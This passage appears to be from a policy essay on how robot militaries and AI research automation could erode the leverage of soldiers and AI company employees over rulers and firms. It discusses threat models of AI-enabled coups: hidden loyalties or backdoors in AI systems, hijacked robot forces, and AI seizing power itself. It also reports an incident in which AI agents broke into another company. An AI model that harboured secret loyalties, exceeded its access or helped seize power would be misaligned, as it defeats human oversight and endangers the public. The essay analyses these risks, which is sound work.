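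More soldiers do not always make people safer. Acemoglu and colleagues contrast Costa Rica, which disbanded its army in 1949 and has remained a democracy, with Guatemala and El Salvador, where armies built to protect the rich took power for themselves. But Costa Rica got rid of its army's weapons as well as its soldiers, whereas automation would remove only the soldiers.

### How robots would change the balance

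Robots would first reduce the number of people needed to exert a given amount of force. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Ukrainian crews using software from Swarmer needed three people for a group drone attack that would otherwise have taken nine. If one person could supervise 20 police robots, the ruler who needed 42,000 officers to keep 10,000 on the streets would need about 2,100 operators, plus technicians. If machines later did the repairs, the ruler would no longer need most of the technicians.

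A refusal would also do less damage, because colleagues could take over an operator's robots, whereas a ruler loses the work of any soldier who refuses. If a fifth of the 42,000 officers refused to work, only 8,000 would be on the streets at any time instead of 10,000. If a fifth of the operators refused, each of the others could supervise 25 robots instead of 20, and all 10,000 robots would keep working.

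If machines replaced soldiers and police, control would move towards whoever issues the orders, writes the software and holds the passwords. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a dictator could use a loyal force of drones and robots to suppress uprisings, but also that others could take control of it through political manoeuvring, hidden software backdoors, insiders or hacking. It singles out cyber-attack as attractive to foreign enemies. Hacking a tank can let an enemy use it instead of just destroying it.

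The designers of robot soldiers and police would decide in advance which orders the machines refuse. They could create a safeguard by building robots that refuse to fire on peaceful crowds, however much the ruler pays. But machines running the same software would all obey or all refuse. Suppose 100 commanders each have an independent 5 per cent chance of refusing an unlawful order. The chance that at least one refuses is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99 per cent. If 100 robot units run one program that has a 5 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that any of them refuses is 5 per cent. Governments have also fallen when a few units changed sides and others, guessing who would win, followed. Identical programs would remove that guessing.

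### The case that AI could enable a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) develop this argument in most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They argue that anyone seizing power has always needed many collaborators, any of whom could refuse or reveal the plan, and that advanced AI could replace them. They identify three main risks. A leader might order the state's AI systems to be loyal to him rather than to the law. A developer might give the systems a secret loyalty that nobody else can detect. Or a few people might have sole access to AI that is far better than anyone else's at planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons.

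Past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stayed out, so Davidson and colleagues think a modest robotic force might be enough for a coup. They recommend that governments and developers build AI systems that refuse to help with coups, inspect them for hidden loyalties, and divide control of military AI among several people and institutions.

One reader who replied to the paper argued that such a coup would make it easier for AI systems to seize power for themselves. A plotter has to trust the machines to take power for him, and he can't easily use people to control them at the same time. A cautious ruler might therefore keep human soldiers to guard against his own robots. But the danger would restrain only a plotter who took it seriously, and people who attempt coups already accept a high risk of prison or death.

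Designing machines to refuse illegitimate orders is difficult. In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution in which it asks its Claude models to refuse to help with illegitimate seizures of power, as soldiers and officials have sometimes done. The document covers Anthropic's general models but not every specialized one, and a government that buys or builds its own system can choose other instructions. Even a robot that always followed the law might not recognize a takeover in which a ruler changed the law first, as Hungary's government did when it lowered the retirement age of judges.

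### How far automation had gone by late 2026

Ukraine had the most experience with robotic warfare. By 2025 small drones caused most casualties at the front, and Ukrainian factories made millions of them a year. Pilots still steered most of these drones, but some could fly the last stretch on their own to a target the pilot had chosen, because jamming often cut the radio link. In December 2024 a Ukrainian brigade said it had attacked a Russian position near Kharkiv using only ground robots and drones.

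*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists Turkey's Kargu-2 drone as able to find and attack people without constant guidance. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used such drones against retreating fighters, but did not show that any of them had killed someone without a human decision.

The war also showed how many people a heavily automated army still needs. In January 2025 President Zelensky said Ukraine had 880,000 troops, and in September President Putin said Russia had more than 700,000 at the front. Drones need people to build, launch, repair and supply them, and infantry still have to hold the ground. The US Air Force once estimated that keeping one Predator drone in the air around the clock took nearly 170 people.

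| Field | What machines could do | What people still did |
|---|---|---|
| Flying drones | steer to a chosen target, sometimes find one | choose most targets, launch, repair and supply |
| Ground robots | carry supplies, lay mines, occasionally attack | steer them and hold territory |
| Police robots | disarm bombs, patrol, film | make arrests and control crowds |
| Surveillance | match faces, search messages, rank suspects | question and detain people |

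Police robots were much less advanced than military drones, and none of these could clear a square of 70,000 people. In 2016 Dallas police used a bomb-disposal robot carrying an explosive to kill a gunman who had shot five officers dead, but an officer controlled the robot throughout. In 2022 San Francisco's supervisors voted to let police use robots to kill in extreme cases, then reversed the decision a week later after protests. In 2024 police in the Chinese city of Wenzhou tested a ball-shaped patrol robot whose maker says it can fire nets and tear gas.

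Surveillance was further ahead, because software can do most of the monitoring once the cameras are in place. In a 2023 investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 2,000 Russian court cases and found that facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of protesters. A government with such tools would need fewer informers than the Stasi did. It could also arrest organizers at home, so fewer soldiers would have to face a crowd and decide whether to shoot.

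### What rules required a human decision

By late 2026 no treaty in force specifically required a person to approve each use of force. In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further talks on autonomous weapons, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The UN secretary-general had asked governments to agree on a binding treaty by 2026. The laws of war apply to all weapons and regulate whom an army may attack, but they don't set how many people must consent to an attack.

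The US Defense Department's directive on autonomous weapons, last revised in January 2023, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review some weapons before the department develops or deploys them. The directive doesn't require an operator to approve every strike, and a defence secretary can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi agreed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, but they signed nothing binding. The EU's AI Act has rules on human oversight, but it doesn't cover military systems.

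A rule that requires approval can also become a formality. In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972 reported, citing intelligence officers, that the army had used an AI system called Lavender to mark as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike. The army denied that it used AI to identify terrorists and said that analysts checked each target independently. If the officers' account is right, their review was little more thorough than the hurried checks of insurance claims at Cigna.

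### Whether soldiers would be the last workers needed

Soldiers might keep their jobs longer than most workers, because fighting takes place in mud, rubble and crowds, where robots do badly and enemies try to break them. Rulers may also trust people more than software that a foreign power could hack.

A factory owner waits until robots do the work more cheaply, but a ruler might pay extra to replace soldiers because they could overthrow him. Suppose he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance each year that the army will remove him, and he values staying in power at 400. His expected loss is 20 a year, so he would switch to machines even if they cost up to 20 a year more than the soldiers. He would then depend on the people who maintain the software, some of whom have already protested against military contracts.

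The history of the janissaries, the Ottoman sultans' standing infantry, suggests how soldiers might lose their leverage. Sultan Selim III built a separate army on European lines, and in 1807 a revolt that the janissaries supported deposed him and ended the project. His cousin Mahmud II tried again. He first won over the artillery, and when the janissaries rebelled in June 1826, its guns shelled their barracks. Thousands died, and he abolished the corps. The janissaries lost their leverage within a day once another force was ready to fight them.

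Soldiers would probably keep their leverage for some years after many office workers had lost theirs, because armies still need far more people than their use of drones might suggest. Eventually, though, a ruler would need only a much smaller group of commanders, operators and engineers. The speed of that change would depend partly on politics. A ruler afraid of his army would replace soldiers quickly, while one facing a dangerous neighbour might hold back to avoid provoking his own troops.

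### Allies of the public or a privileged guard

In February 2011 Egypt's army refused to fire on the crowds in Cairo, and President Hosni Mubarak resigned. In July 2013 it removed his elected successor, Mohamed Morsi, after huge protests against him. Six weeks later security forces broke up a sit-in by Morsi's supporters and killed at least 817 people, by Human Rights Watch's count. In both 2011 and 2013 the generals protected the army's position, which happened to help the protesters in 2011. Kingma Neu (2021) notes that coups during protest movements typically end in military rule and repression, whereas a defection can help the movement win.

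A smaller force would have fewer ties to the rest of the population. If each of the 2 million American soldiers and police has 20 close relatives and friends, together they have as many as 40 million, and some of those people would be in any large crowd. A force of 4,000 operators would have at most 80,000. The ruler could house the operators comfortably, pay them as the loyalty formula requires and recruit them from families that support him. An operator's refusal would matter more than an ordinary soldier's does now, but operators would have much less reason to refuse.

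A law that required a person to approve each use of force could help if it spread the approvals among many people. If 5,000 officers each controlled two robots, a ruler who wanted 10,000 robots to clear a square would need the consent of all 5,000 officers, but he would need only one person's consent if a single commander could approve the whole operation. Conscripts would be the least likely to become a privileged guard, because they serve for a year or two and then return to civilian life. But governments have mostly kept conscription because they needed the troops, and a ruler with enough robots would have no military reason to continue it.

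## Employees of the leading AI companies

The engineers whose software might replace soldiers are far fewer than the soldiers. In late 2026 these engineers have more leverage than almost any other employees, because rival companies compete to hire them. But they may lose it sooner, because their employers are trying to automate their work.

### How many people hold it

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires*. Infobae's *cuánto gana un empleado de OpenAI en Reino Unido* (2026) puts OpenAI's staff at 4,000. Google and Meta don't publish staff numbers for their AI laboratories, but each laboratory probably employs several thousand people. Together, the leading AI companies may have about 20,000 people working on AI, or one for every 35 police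 officers in the United States.

Many employees of the leading AI companies work in sales, accounting or government relations. No company says how many researchers it could lose before work on its next model stopped. OpenAI's published credits for GPT-4 named roughly 280 people in 2023, and Google's first report on its Gemini models listed more than 900. Both lists include people with minor roles. A reasonable guess is that each company has a few hundred essential researchers, and that there are one or two thousand in all.

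### Why companies fear losing them

Few people have trained a model on tens of thousands of chips, and much of what they know is which methods failed. Companies keep these results secret, so the quickest way for a rival to learn them is to hire someone who was there. California, where most of the leading AI companies are based, does not enforce contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor. Google DeepMind has reportedly barred some of its staff in Britain from doing so for up to a year.

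Competition for these employees has raised their pay sharply. OpenAI's British subsidiary had an average of 110 staff in 2025, who cost it about £2.3 million each (Ingham, 2026, *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025*). Infobae reports that average pay there more than doubled in a year and attributes the rise to Meta. Altman said Meta had offered his staff bonuses of $100 million and that nobody had accepted, but Meta later hired several OpenAI researchers.

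Employees who leave together can do more damage than one who leaves alone. Former OpenAI researchers founded Anthropic in January 2021, and investors valued it at about $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day on the stock market, 19 November 2026. Another group would struggle to repeat this without a rich backer. Anthropic has $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*. Researchers who leave therefore need a rival that already has chips.

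Even a complete walkout would hurt a company slowly, because its existing models could keep serving customers with few staff. Suppose a company earns $180 million a day, about what Anthropic earned in the third quarter of 2026, and loses 5 per cent of its remaining customers each month that it fails to improve its models. A one-week strike would cost it very little. After six months it would have lost about a quarter of its customers and would be earning $48 million a day less. Staff who want a quick concession have to convince managers that they would stay away for months.

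### What staff have won and lost

In 2017 Google agreed to help the US Defense Department analyse drone footage under a programme called Project Maven. About 4,000 employees signed a letter against it in 2018, and around a dozen resigned. That June Google said it would let the contract expire, and it published principles that ruled out work on weapons. The concession cost Google little, since executives had hoped the work might grow to $250 million a year, only about 0.2 per cent of the company's 2017 revenue. Other contractors took over the work, and in February 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to work on weapons.

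Google responded much more harshly to protests against Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which it and Amazon had agreed in 2021 to supply cloud computing to the Israeli government. On 16 April 2024 employees occupied Google offices in New York and California, and police arrested nine of them. Google dismissed about 50 people and kept the contract. The protesters were a tiny part of a workforce of roughly 180,000, and most had no skills that Google would struggle to replace.

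OpenAI's staff had far more power in November 2023. The board dismissed Altman on a Friday, saying he had not been "consistently candid". By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had threatened to move to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs and had plenty of computing power. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board. Staff had been about to sell shares at an $86 billion valuation, and his dismissal put the sale at risk. Many may also have signed out of loyalty or because they feared the company would collapse, but their principles and financial interests both supported his return.

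In February 2026 the Defense Department insisted that Anthropic allow any lawful use of Claude. Anthropic refused to let the department use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees signed an open letter, *We Will Not Be Divided*, urging their companies to keep the same limits. President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and within hours OpenAI announced an agreement with the department. After criticism from staff and the public, OpenAI added wording against domestic surveillance. More than 30 OpenAI and Google employees filed a brief supporting Anthropic's lawsuit, and in March a federal judge temporarily blocked the measures against the company. The employees did not prevent OpenAI's deal, though they may have influenced its terms.

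The largest joint action came on 28 July 2026, soon after OpenAI's agents broke into the software company Hugging Face. More than 1,100 people signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter asking the US government to slow AI development so that safety and security measures could catch up (ABC7, *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown*, 2026). They worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Washenko, *AI company employees petition US government for regulation*, 2026), and included vice presidents at Meta and Google (WFTV, *Tech industry workers urge U.S. government to slow pace of A.I. development*, 2026). Of the signatories, 394 were OpenAI employees, about a tenth of the company's staff.

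In September Altman and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slower pace, and their companies promised outside evaluators more access. A summer of security incidents contributed to this, and the letter may have too. The Trump administration and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg oppose a slowdown, according to Mediafax's *Cercetători concediați de OpenAI denunță riscurile legate de inteligența artificială*. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the company's stock-market filing to mean that it does not intend to slow down alone.

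| Case | Staff who took part | What followed | Financial interest of staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Maven, 2018 | about 4,000 signed | Google let the contract expire | slightly against |
| OpenAI, November 2023 | more than 700 of about 770 | Altman returned | strongly in favour |
| Project Nimbus, 2024 | dozens | about 50 dismissals, contract kept | against, since they risked their jobs |
| Military use, 2026 | hundreds signed | OpenAI made a deal, then changed some wording | somewhat against |
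| Pacing the Frontier, 2026 | more than 1,100 signed | promises of outside evaluators, no binding slowdown | probably against |

A slowdown could reduce the value of signatories' shares, although if it applied to every company, it would also protect the leaders from being overtaken. Five cases are too few to show a firm pattern, but staff won their biggest concession in 2023, when nearly all of them wanted the same thing and another employer was ready to hire them. No comparable share of a company's staff has threatened to leave over a cause that would cost them money.

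### Shares that staff have yet to earn

AI companies give their staff much of their pay in shares or options, the right to buy shares later at a fixed price. These vest over several years, so an employee who leaves early forfeits the rest. On 30 September, holders of Anthropic options had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested, according to International Business Times. The unvested $46 billion comes to nearly $9 million for each current employee. Antena 3's *Aproape toți angajații Anthropic sunt acum milionari* cites an estimate that 96 per cent of the staff have holdings worth more than $1 million. The head of the share marketplace behind that estimate says that people knew what leaving Anthropic would cost them, so few left.

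Staff also lose money if their protest hurts the company. Anthropic's employees held about $232 billion of equity at the price of its first share sale, an average of roughly $44 million each. A 10 per cent fall in the share price would cost the average employee $4.4 million. Holdings vary widely, because people who joined before 2024 hold much more than recent recruits.

Shares that have vested can have the opposite effect. An employee with $10 million in the bank can afford to resign in protest, which most nurses and dockworkers can't. Anthropic let employees sell 10 per cent of their shares on the first day of trading and will let them sell another 35 per cent after its first results. After that, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*, most must set the price and date of each sale at least 30 days ahead, and many must wait 60 days. The rule reduces the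 risk of insider trading, but it also prevents staff from selling suddenly in protest.

OpenAI's staff have less freedom to sell their shares. Shares make up about two-thirds of its London staff's pay, and in practice staff can sell them only when the company arranges a sale to investors, according to Dagens PS's *OpenAI-anställda får 30 miljoner var*. Altman has said that OpenAI will not go public in 2026.

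Owning shares gives staff little say over either company. Anthropic's *Form S-1* (2026) describes a special class of stock for employees other than the founders, which carries votes only on limited matters. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together could overrule the trust that elects most of the directors. Employees might therefore matter in a dispute between the founders and the trust, though they could not overrule the trust by themselves.

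### Secrecy and dismissal

A strike needs many people, but one employee can reveal what a company is doing. Companies therefore try to keep employees from disclosing information as well as from leaving. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticize it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign even though he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After the news site Vox reported the terms, OpenAI apologized and released former staff from them.

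The limits on disclosure became a public dispute again in October 2026, when news emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers. OpenAI says they broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni dispute this in an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, in the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. He says he followed company policy as it then stood, while OpenAI was still writing the rules. Wang says she opened a sensitive email by accident because OpenAI had failed to remove her access to an executive's inbox, and that she reported it within minutes. Balesni says he shared material outside the company with his managers' knowledge, and that he was told in his exit call that he talked too much to outside safety groups (KJZZ,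 *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026).

No independent body has established whose account is right, but the dismissals could deter other employees from speaking up either way. Wang warned her former colleagues that anyone who raises concerns or works closely with outside safety groups "could be next", according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*. OpenAI says it does not fire people for raising concerns, and one of its research managers told staff that he fully agreed with the letter's recommendations.

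Staff who resign can speak more freely, though they lose access to new information. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and accused both it and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "playing with our lives". KJZZ reports that his resignation drew lawmakers' attention. David Robinson resigned from OpenAI a few weeks later and criticized its attitude to risk.

### Legal protection for whistleblowers

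California's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It bars developers of the most capable models from punishing certain employees who report that the company has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for internal reports.

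The protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who discovers a danger by chance may not be covered. It also applies only to reports made to certain people, such as the state attorney general, a federal authority or a manager, and not to reports made to METR or a journalist. California's older whistleblower law covers all employees, but mainly when they report a suspected breach of the law to the authorities or their employer.

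In the European Union, the general rules on whistleblowers have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. They protect staff who report to a regulator and, in some cases, such as imminent danger to the public, those who go to the press. British law, which covers Google DeepMind's staff in London, protects workers who reasonably believe that they are disclosing a danger to health or safety in the public interest. US securities law protects people who report fraud against investors. Anthropic's staff gained more of this protection when the company listed its shares, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having deceived investors. A Senate bill that Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025 would protect people who report AI dangers across the United States.

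These laws could make disclosure less risky, but they give nobody a right to strike or to stop the release of a model. Compensation is also slow. A researcher who wins a lawsuit after three years has spent those years without access to the models she was worried about.

### Rivals strengthen and weaken staff

Competition between AI companies helps employees in a dispute with their own company, because they can strengthen a rival by leaving. It weakens their influence over the government or the whole industry, because a refusal at one company does little to hinder the government if a rival will sell it a model that is nearly as good. The Defense Department had this alternative in 2026 when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI.

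Staff would need to act across several companies to remove that option, and the 2026 letters were a first step. But joint action is hard when companies forbid their staff to share secrets with competitors. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep their models' reasoning readable to humans, which he says required constant contact with outsiders. Chinese companies also build capable models, and their employees have much less freedom to protest.

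### AI that does their work

By Anthropic's own measure, its models are rapidly taking over its research. Anthropic (September 2026), in a post on measuring the pace of AI development, says that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Claude still worked under human supervision when it led, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. According to prospectus figures reported by Mint, Claude wrote 90 per cent of the code that Anthropic added in September, and the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day as in 2024.

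OpenAI's research teams used 3.1 days of agents' work for every day of human work, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI's research organization runs 3.1 agent-workdays of effort for every one workday*, though people still set priorities and judged results. OpenAI (September 2026) says in *Research acceleration* that it now has an AI system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

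Companies that sell AI have reason to report impressive numbers, and more code does not necessarily mean more progress. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026). OpenAI's agents also still needed human intervention in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (September 2026).

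In an independent test with a similar result, Kirgis and colleagues (*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, July 2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. Two papers are a small sample, and newer models have come out since. The test still bears directly on leverage, because after a walkout nobody would be there to tell a company which of its agents' results were wrong.

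AI agents can reduce employees' leverage even while the agents still need supervision. If half the researchers walk out, those who remain can each try to supervise twice as many agents. The company then loses less than half of its output, unless checking the agents' work already takes up all their time.

### How long the leverage would last

On a fast forecast, most of these employees' leverage would be gone by the end of 2028. OpenAI's target is less than a year and a half away. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark sees a roughly 60 per cent chance that AI will build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* (May 2026). Anthropic's figures can suggest an even shorter time. If the share of work that Claude leads followed an S-shaped (logistic) curve through 1 per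 cent in February and 26 per cent in August, it would pass 90 per cent by February 2027. But a curve drawn through two self-reported points is a poor forecast, and the last tasks to automate are likely to be the hardest.

Employees could keep their leverage for decades if AI progresses slowly. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) gives 2050 as the median expert's date for AI that outperforms nearly all professionals in mainly non-physical occupations, assuming that it arrives this century. AI would probably outperform AI researchers earlier than most of those professionals, because the companies are putting so much effort into automating AI research. The institute has also said that its median expert seems to be substantially underestimating progress, so the 2040s are a late estimate for AI research. Even on the slow forecast,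 today's staff could lose some of their leverage, since many more people could learn their skills in 20 years.

Employees' inside knowledge could still give them leverage after their skills stopped being scarce, because even a company that needed no researchers would have a few people who knew what its systems were doing. But with 50 such people instead of 5,000, a company could trace a leak much more easily and pay each of them far more to keep quiet. Korbak and colleagues want OpenAI to keep its promise to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to that of employees. Evaluators without shares would have less to lose by speaking out, but the company could withdraw their access unless a law required their presence.

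## How few supporters a ruler could need

Soldiers, doctors and AI researchers all lose leverage when those in charge can manage with fewer of them. Selectorate theory is political scientists' best-known attempt to explain how leaders behave when they depend on a few supporters instead of many. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set it out at length in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003).

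### Public goods and private rewards

The selectorate (S) is everyone with a formal say in choosing a leader, and the winning coalition (W) is the part of it whose support the leader must keep. In a democracy, the selectorate is adult citizens and the coalition is enough voters to win an election, according to lecture slides from the University of Chicago (2023). In a one-party state, the selectorate is party members and the coalition is the central committee. In a junta, the selectorate is military officers and the coalition is a critical group of generals and colonels.

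Even a democratic leader may need the support of far fewer than half the voters. *Building Blocks of Politics* quotes the 2003 book on two-party parliaments, where a prime minister needs half the seats and each member needs about half the votes in one district, so the support of about a quarter of the voters can be enough. In 2024 Britain's Labour Party won 63 per cent of the seats with the votes of about a fifth of registered voters.

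Leaders can spend money on public goods, such as honest courts, which benefit everyone, or on private rewards, such as contracts and bribes, which go only to chosen supporters. Suppose a leader has 1,000 to spend, and spending it all on a public good would be worth 3 to every citizen. If she needs 500 supporters, private rewards come to 2 each, so they prefer the public good. If she needs ten, private rewards come to 100 each. Supporters prefer private rewards when she needs fewer than about 333 of them.

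### Why a small coalition stays loyal

A challenger could offer the leader's ten supporters the full 100 each to change sides, but he would choose his permanent coalition only after taking office, once he knew who liked him best. In *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders*, Bueno de Mesquita, Morrow and colleagues (2002) put a defector's chance of a place in that coalition at W/S, the size of the coalition divided by the size of the selectorate. With ten places and a selectorate of 1,000, the chance is 1 per cent.

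The leader can therefore pay far less than 100. If she spends only on private rewards, a simplified version of their model gives the lowest pay that keeps a supporter loyal:

pay per supporter = (1 − δ) × (R/W) / (1 − δ × W/S)

R is the money available each year, and δ is how much supporters value a reward next year relative to the same reward now. If R is 1,000 and δ is 0.9, a ruler who needs ten supporters pays each of them about 10 a year, or 101 in all, and keeps 899. If she needs 500 supporters, she relies on the public good, which supporters would still receive if they defected, so she has to spend all of R to match a challenger.

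| Supporters needed (W) | Selectorate (S) | Defector's chance of a place | Leader must spend | Each supporter gets | Everyone else gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1,000 | 50% | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 110 | 1.1 | nothing |
| 10 | 1,000 | 1% | 101 | 10.1 | nothing |
| 10 | 20 | 50% | 182 | 18.2 | nothing |

Ten supporters would not want to share their rewards with more people, but a hundred would be better off if the leader needed 500. In their full model, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues also find that members of a small group of supporters want to keep it small, while members of a larger group gain if it grows further, because the leader then has to work harder for them.

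Leaders prefer a small coalition drawn from a large selectorate, the pool of people who could join it. Autocracy with universal suffrage and rigged elections suits them best, because almost anyone could then replace a disloyal insider. In Equatorial Guinea, where every adult may vote, President Teodoro Obiang officially won about 95 per cent of the vote in 2022.

### How well the theory has survived testing

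The 2003 book compared countries on dozens of outcomes, including economic growth, literacy and corruption, and reported that countries with larger coalitions did better on most of them. Autocrats also stay in office about twice as long as democratic leaders on average. Many theories would predict these differences between democracies and dictatorships, but selectorate theory also claims that coalition size explains them better than democracy as a whole does.

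In *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, Clarke and Stone (2008) found a serious flaw in the evidence for that claim. Coalition size and the usual democracy scores have a correlation of 0.8, and the book's statistical method attributed their shared effects to coalition size alone. When Clarke and Stone controlled for democracy properly, 33 of 70 results lost statistical significance or reversed direction. They also found that 64 of the 70 had been exaggerated. The book had linked the largest coalitions to nearly 13.5 more years of life expectancy than the smallest, which Clarke and Stone thought was more than four times too high.

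Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues replied in *Retesting Selectorate Theory* (2008), where they accepted the criticism of the method and ran new tests without it. Coalition size had the predicted effect, and a statistically significant one, on 28 of 31 public goods and private benefits. It also explained more than the other elements of democracy did for 25 of the 31. This is a respectable defence, but the data are crude. The original measure of W took only five values and that of S only three, and both came from the kind of ratings political scientists use to score democracy.

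Leopold II needed fewer supporters to rule the Congo than to rule Belgium. As king of Belgium he shared power with a parliament, which extended the vote to all adult men in 1893. In the Congo, which he ruled as his private possession from 1885 to 1908, he relied on a small circle and an armed force that made people gather rubber, and millions died. His personality cannot explain why he governed the two places so differently. The number of supporters he needed might explain it, but so might racism and the Congo's distance from Belgium.

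Mary Gallagher and Jonathan Hanson have questioned whether formal rules determine whose support a dictator needs. Their doubt matters here because automation could reduce the number of people a ruler needs without changing any rule. A constitution might still give 200 million people a vote while the ruler depended on only a few thousand. The theory predicts how he would treat those few thousand, but not how many he would need.

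### States that do not need taxpayers

Governments funded by oil or minerals are the closest existing equivalent to a government funded by machines. *The Intelligence Curse* compares Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014, and each had been ruled by the same autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109, and a small group around the president kept most of the money.

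The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom the essay quotes, think oil-rich rulers spend on the public when they fear revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion in the southern region of Dhofar that lasted until the mid-1970s. Obiang has faced coup plots but no uprising on that scale. So Omanis had leverage even though their government did not need their taxes. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, overlook this when they claim that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty.

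Drago and Laine doubt that this kind of leverage would survive advanced AI, because a government with better surveillance and armed drones would have less to fear from a revolt. Kuwait suggests a milder outcome. Its emir dissolved the elected parliament in May 2024 and suspended it for up to four years. Citizens kept their subsidies and government jobs but lost their main means of defending them.

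Norway is the usual example of a country that used its oil well. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 per person. The Norwegian economist Steinar Holden doubts that other countries can easily copy Norway, because it already had a stable democracy, honest officials and a critical press when it found oil. Norway is also an imperfect test of what happens when a state stops needing its people, because its government gets only about 30 per cent of its revenue from oil and still depends on Norwegians' work.

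Botswana was one of the world's poorest countries when prospectors found diamonds there in 1967, a year after independence. It had competitive elections, and its government negotiated a half share of the main mining company. The economy then grew faster than almost any other for three decades. Diamonds supplied about a third of government revenue and most exports, but elections still decided who governed. In October 2024, after diamond sales had slumped, voters removed the party that had governed since independence, and it left peacefully. But income inequality remains among the highest in the world, so democracy did not ensure that everyone shared in the wealth.

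Studies of many countries disagree about how often resource wealth makes governments less democratic. Michael Ross examined 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and concluded in 2001 that oil and mineral wealth has this effect. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods, often from before they had found oil, and in 2011 reported that it does not. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

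If AI revenue works the way oil revenue does, rich democracies are in a better position than dictatorships. But even the most oil-dependent rulers have needed soldiers, and the 1978 strike by Iran's oil workers showed that rulers may need workers too. If machines could fight and do their own repairs, a ruler would no longer need soldiers or workers.

### Who would still be in the coalition

A ruler needs a group if its refusal to cooperate could bring him down and he cannot replace it in time. After near-universal automation, he would not need most of the holdout groups.

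| Group | What the ruler would lose without it | Likely place in his coalition |
|---|---|---|
| Small shareholders and pension savers | almost nothing | outside |
| People who control AI, chip and energy firms | machines and revenue, until he takes over the firms | inside, but replaceable |
| Foreign suppliers and their governments | new chips and repairs | outside the selectorate, but he needs them for years |
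| Workers whom buyers prefer to be human | comfort and company | outside, apart from a few favourites |
| Judges and licence holders | legal approval | inside only while others enforce the law |
| Soldiers and police | force | inside, shrinking to commanders and operators |
| Employees of the leading AI companies | working machines that he can trust | inside, shrinking to a few specialists |

Owners are less secure than their wealth suggests. In November 2020, Chinese regulators stopped the stock-market listing of Ant Group, the billionaire Jack Ma's payments company, two days before trading was due to start. Ma later gave up control of the company. A ruler can usually replace an owner if the staff keep working and the police obey, as the Russian government did at Yukos. An owner is harder to remove if only he can authorize changes to the machines.

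A ruler could, in principle, manage with a small security force and the people who run his AI. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, describes how such a group might form. In his scenario, governments exempt AI companies from ordinary rules to compete with rivals, the companies absorb much of the economy, and security concerns then draw them into the state. He considers this unlikely but catastrophic, and his account depends on a few firms staying well ahead of everyone else.

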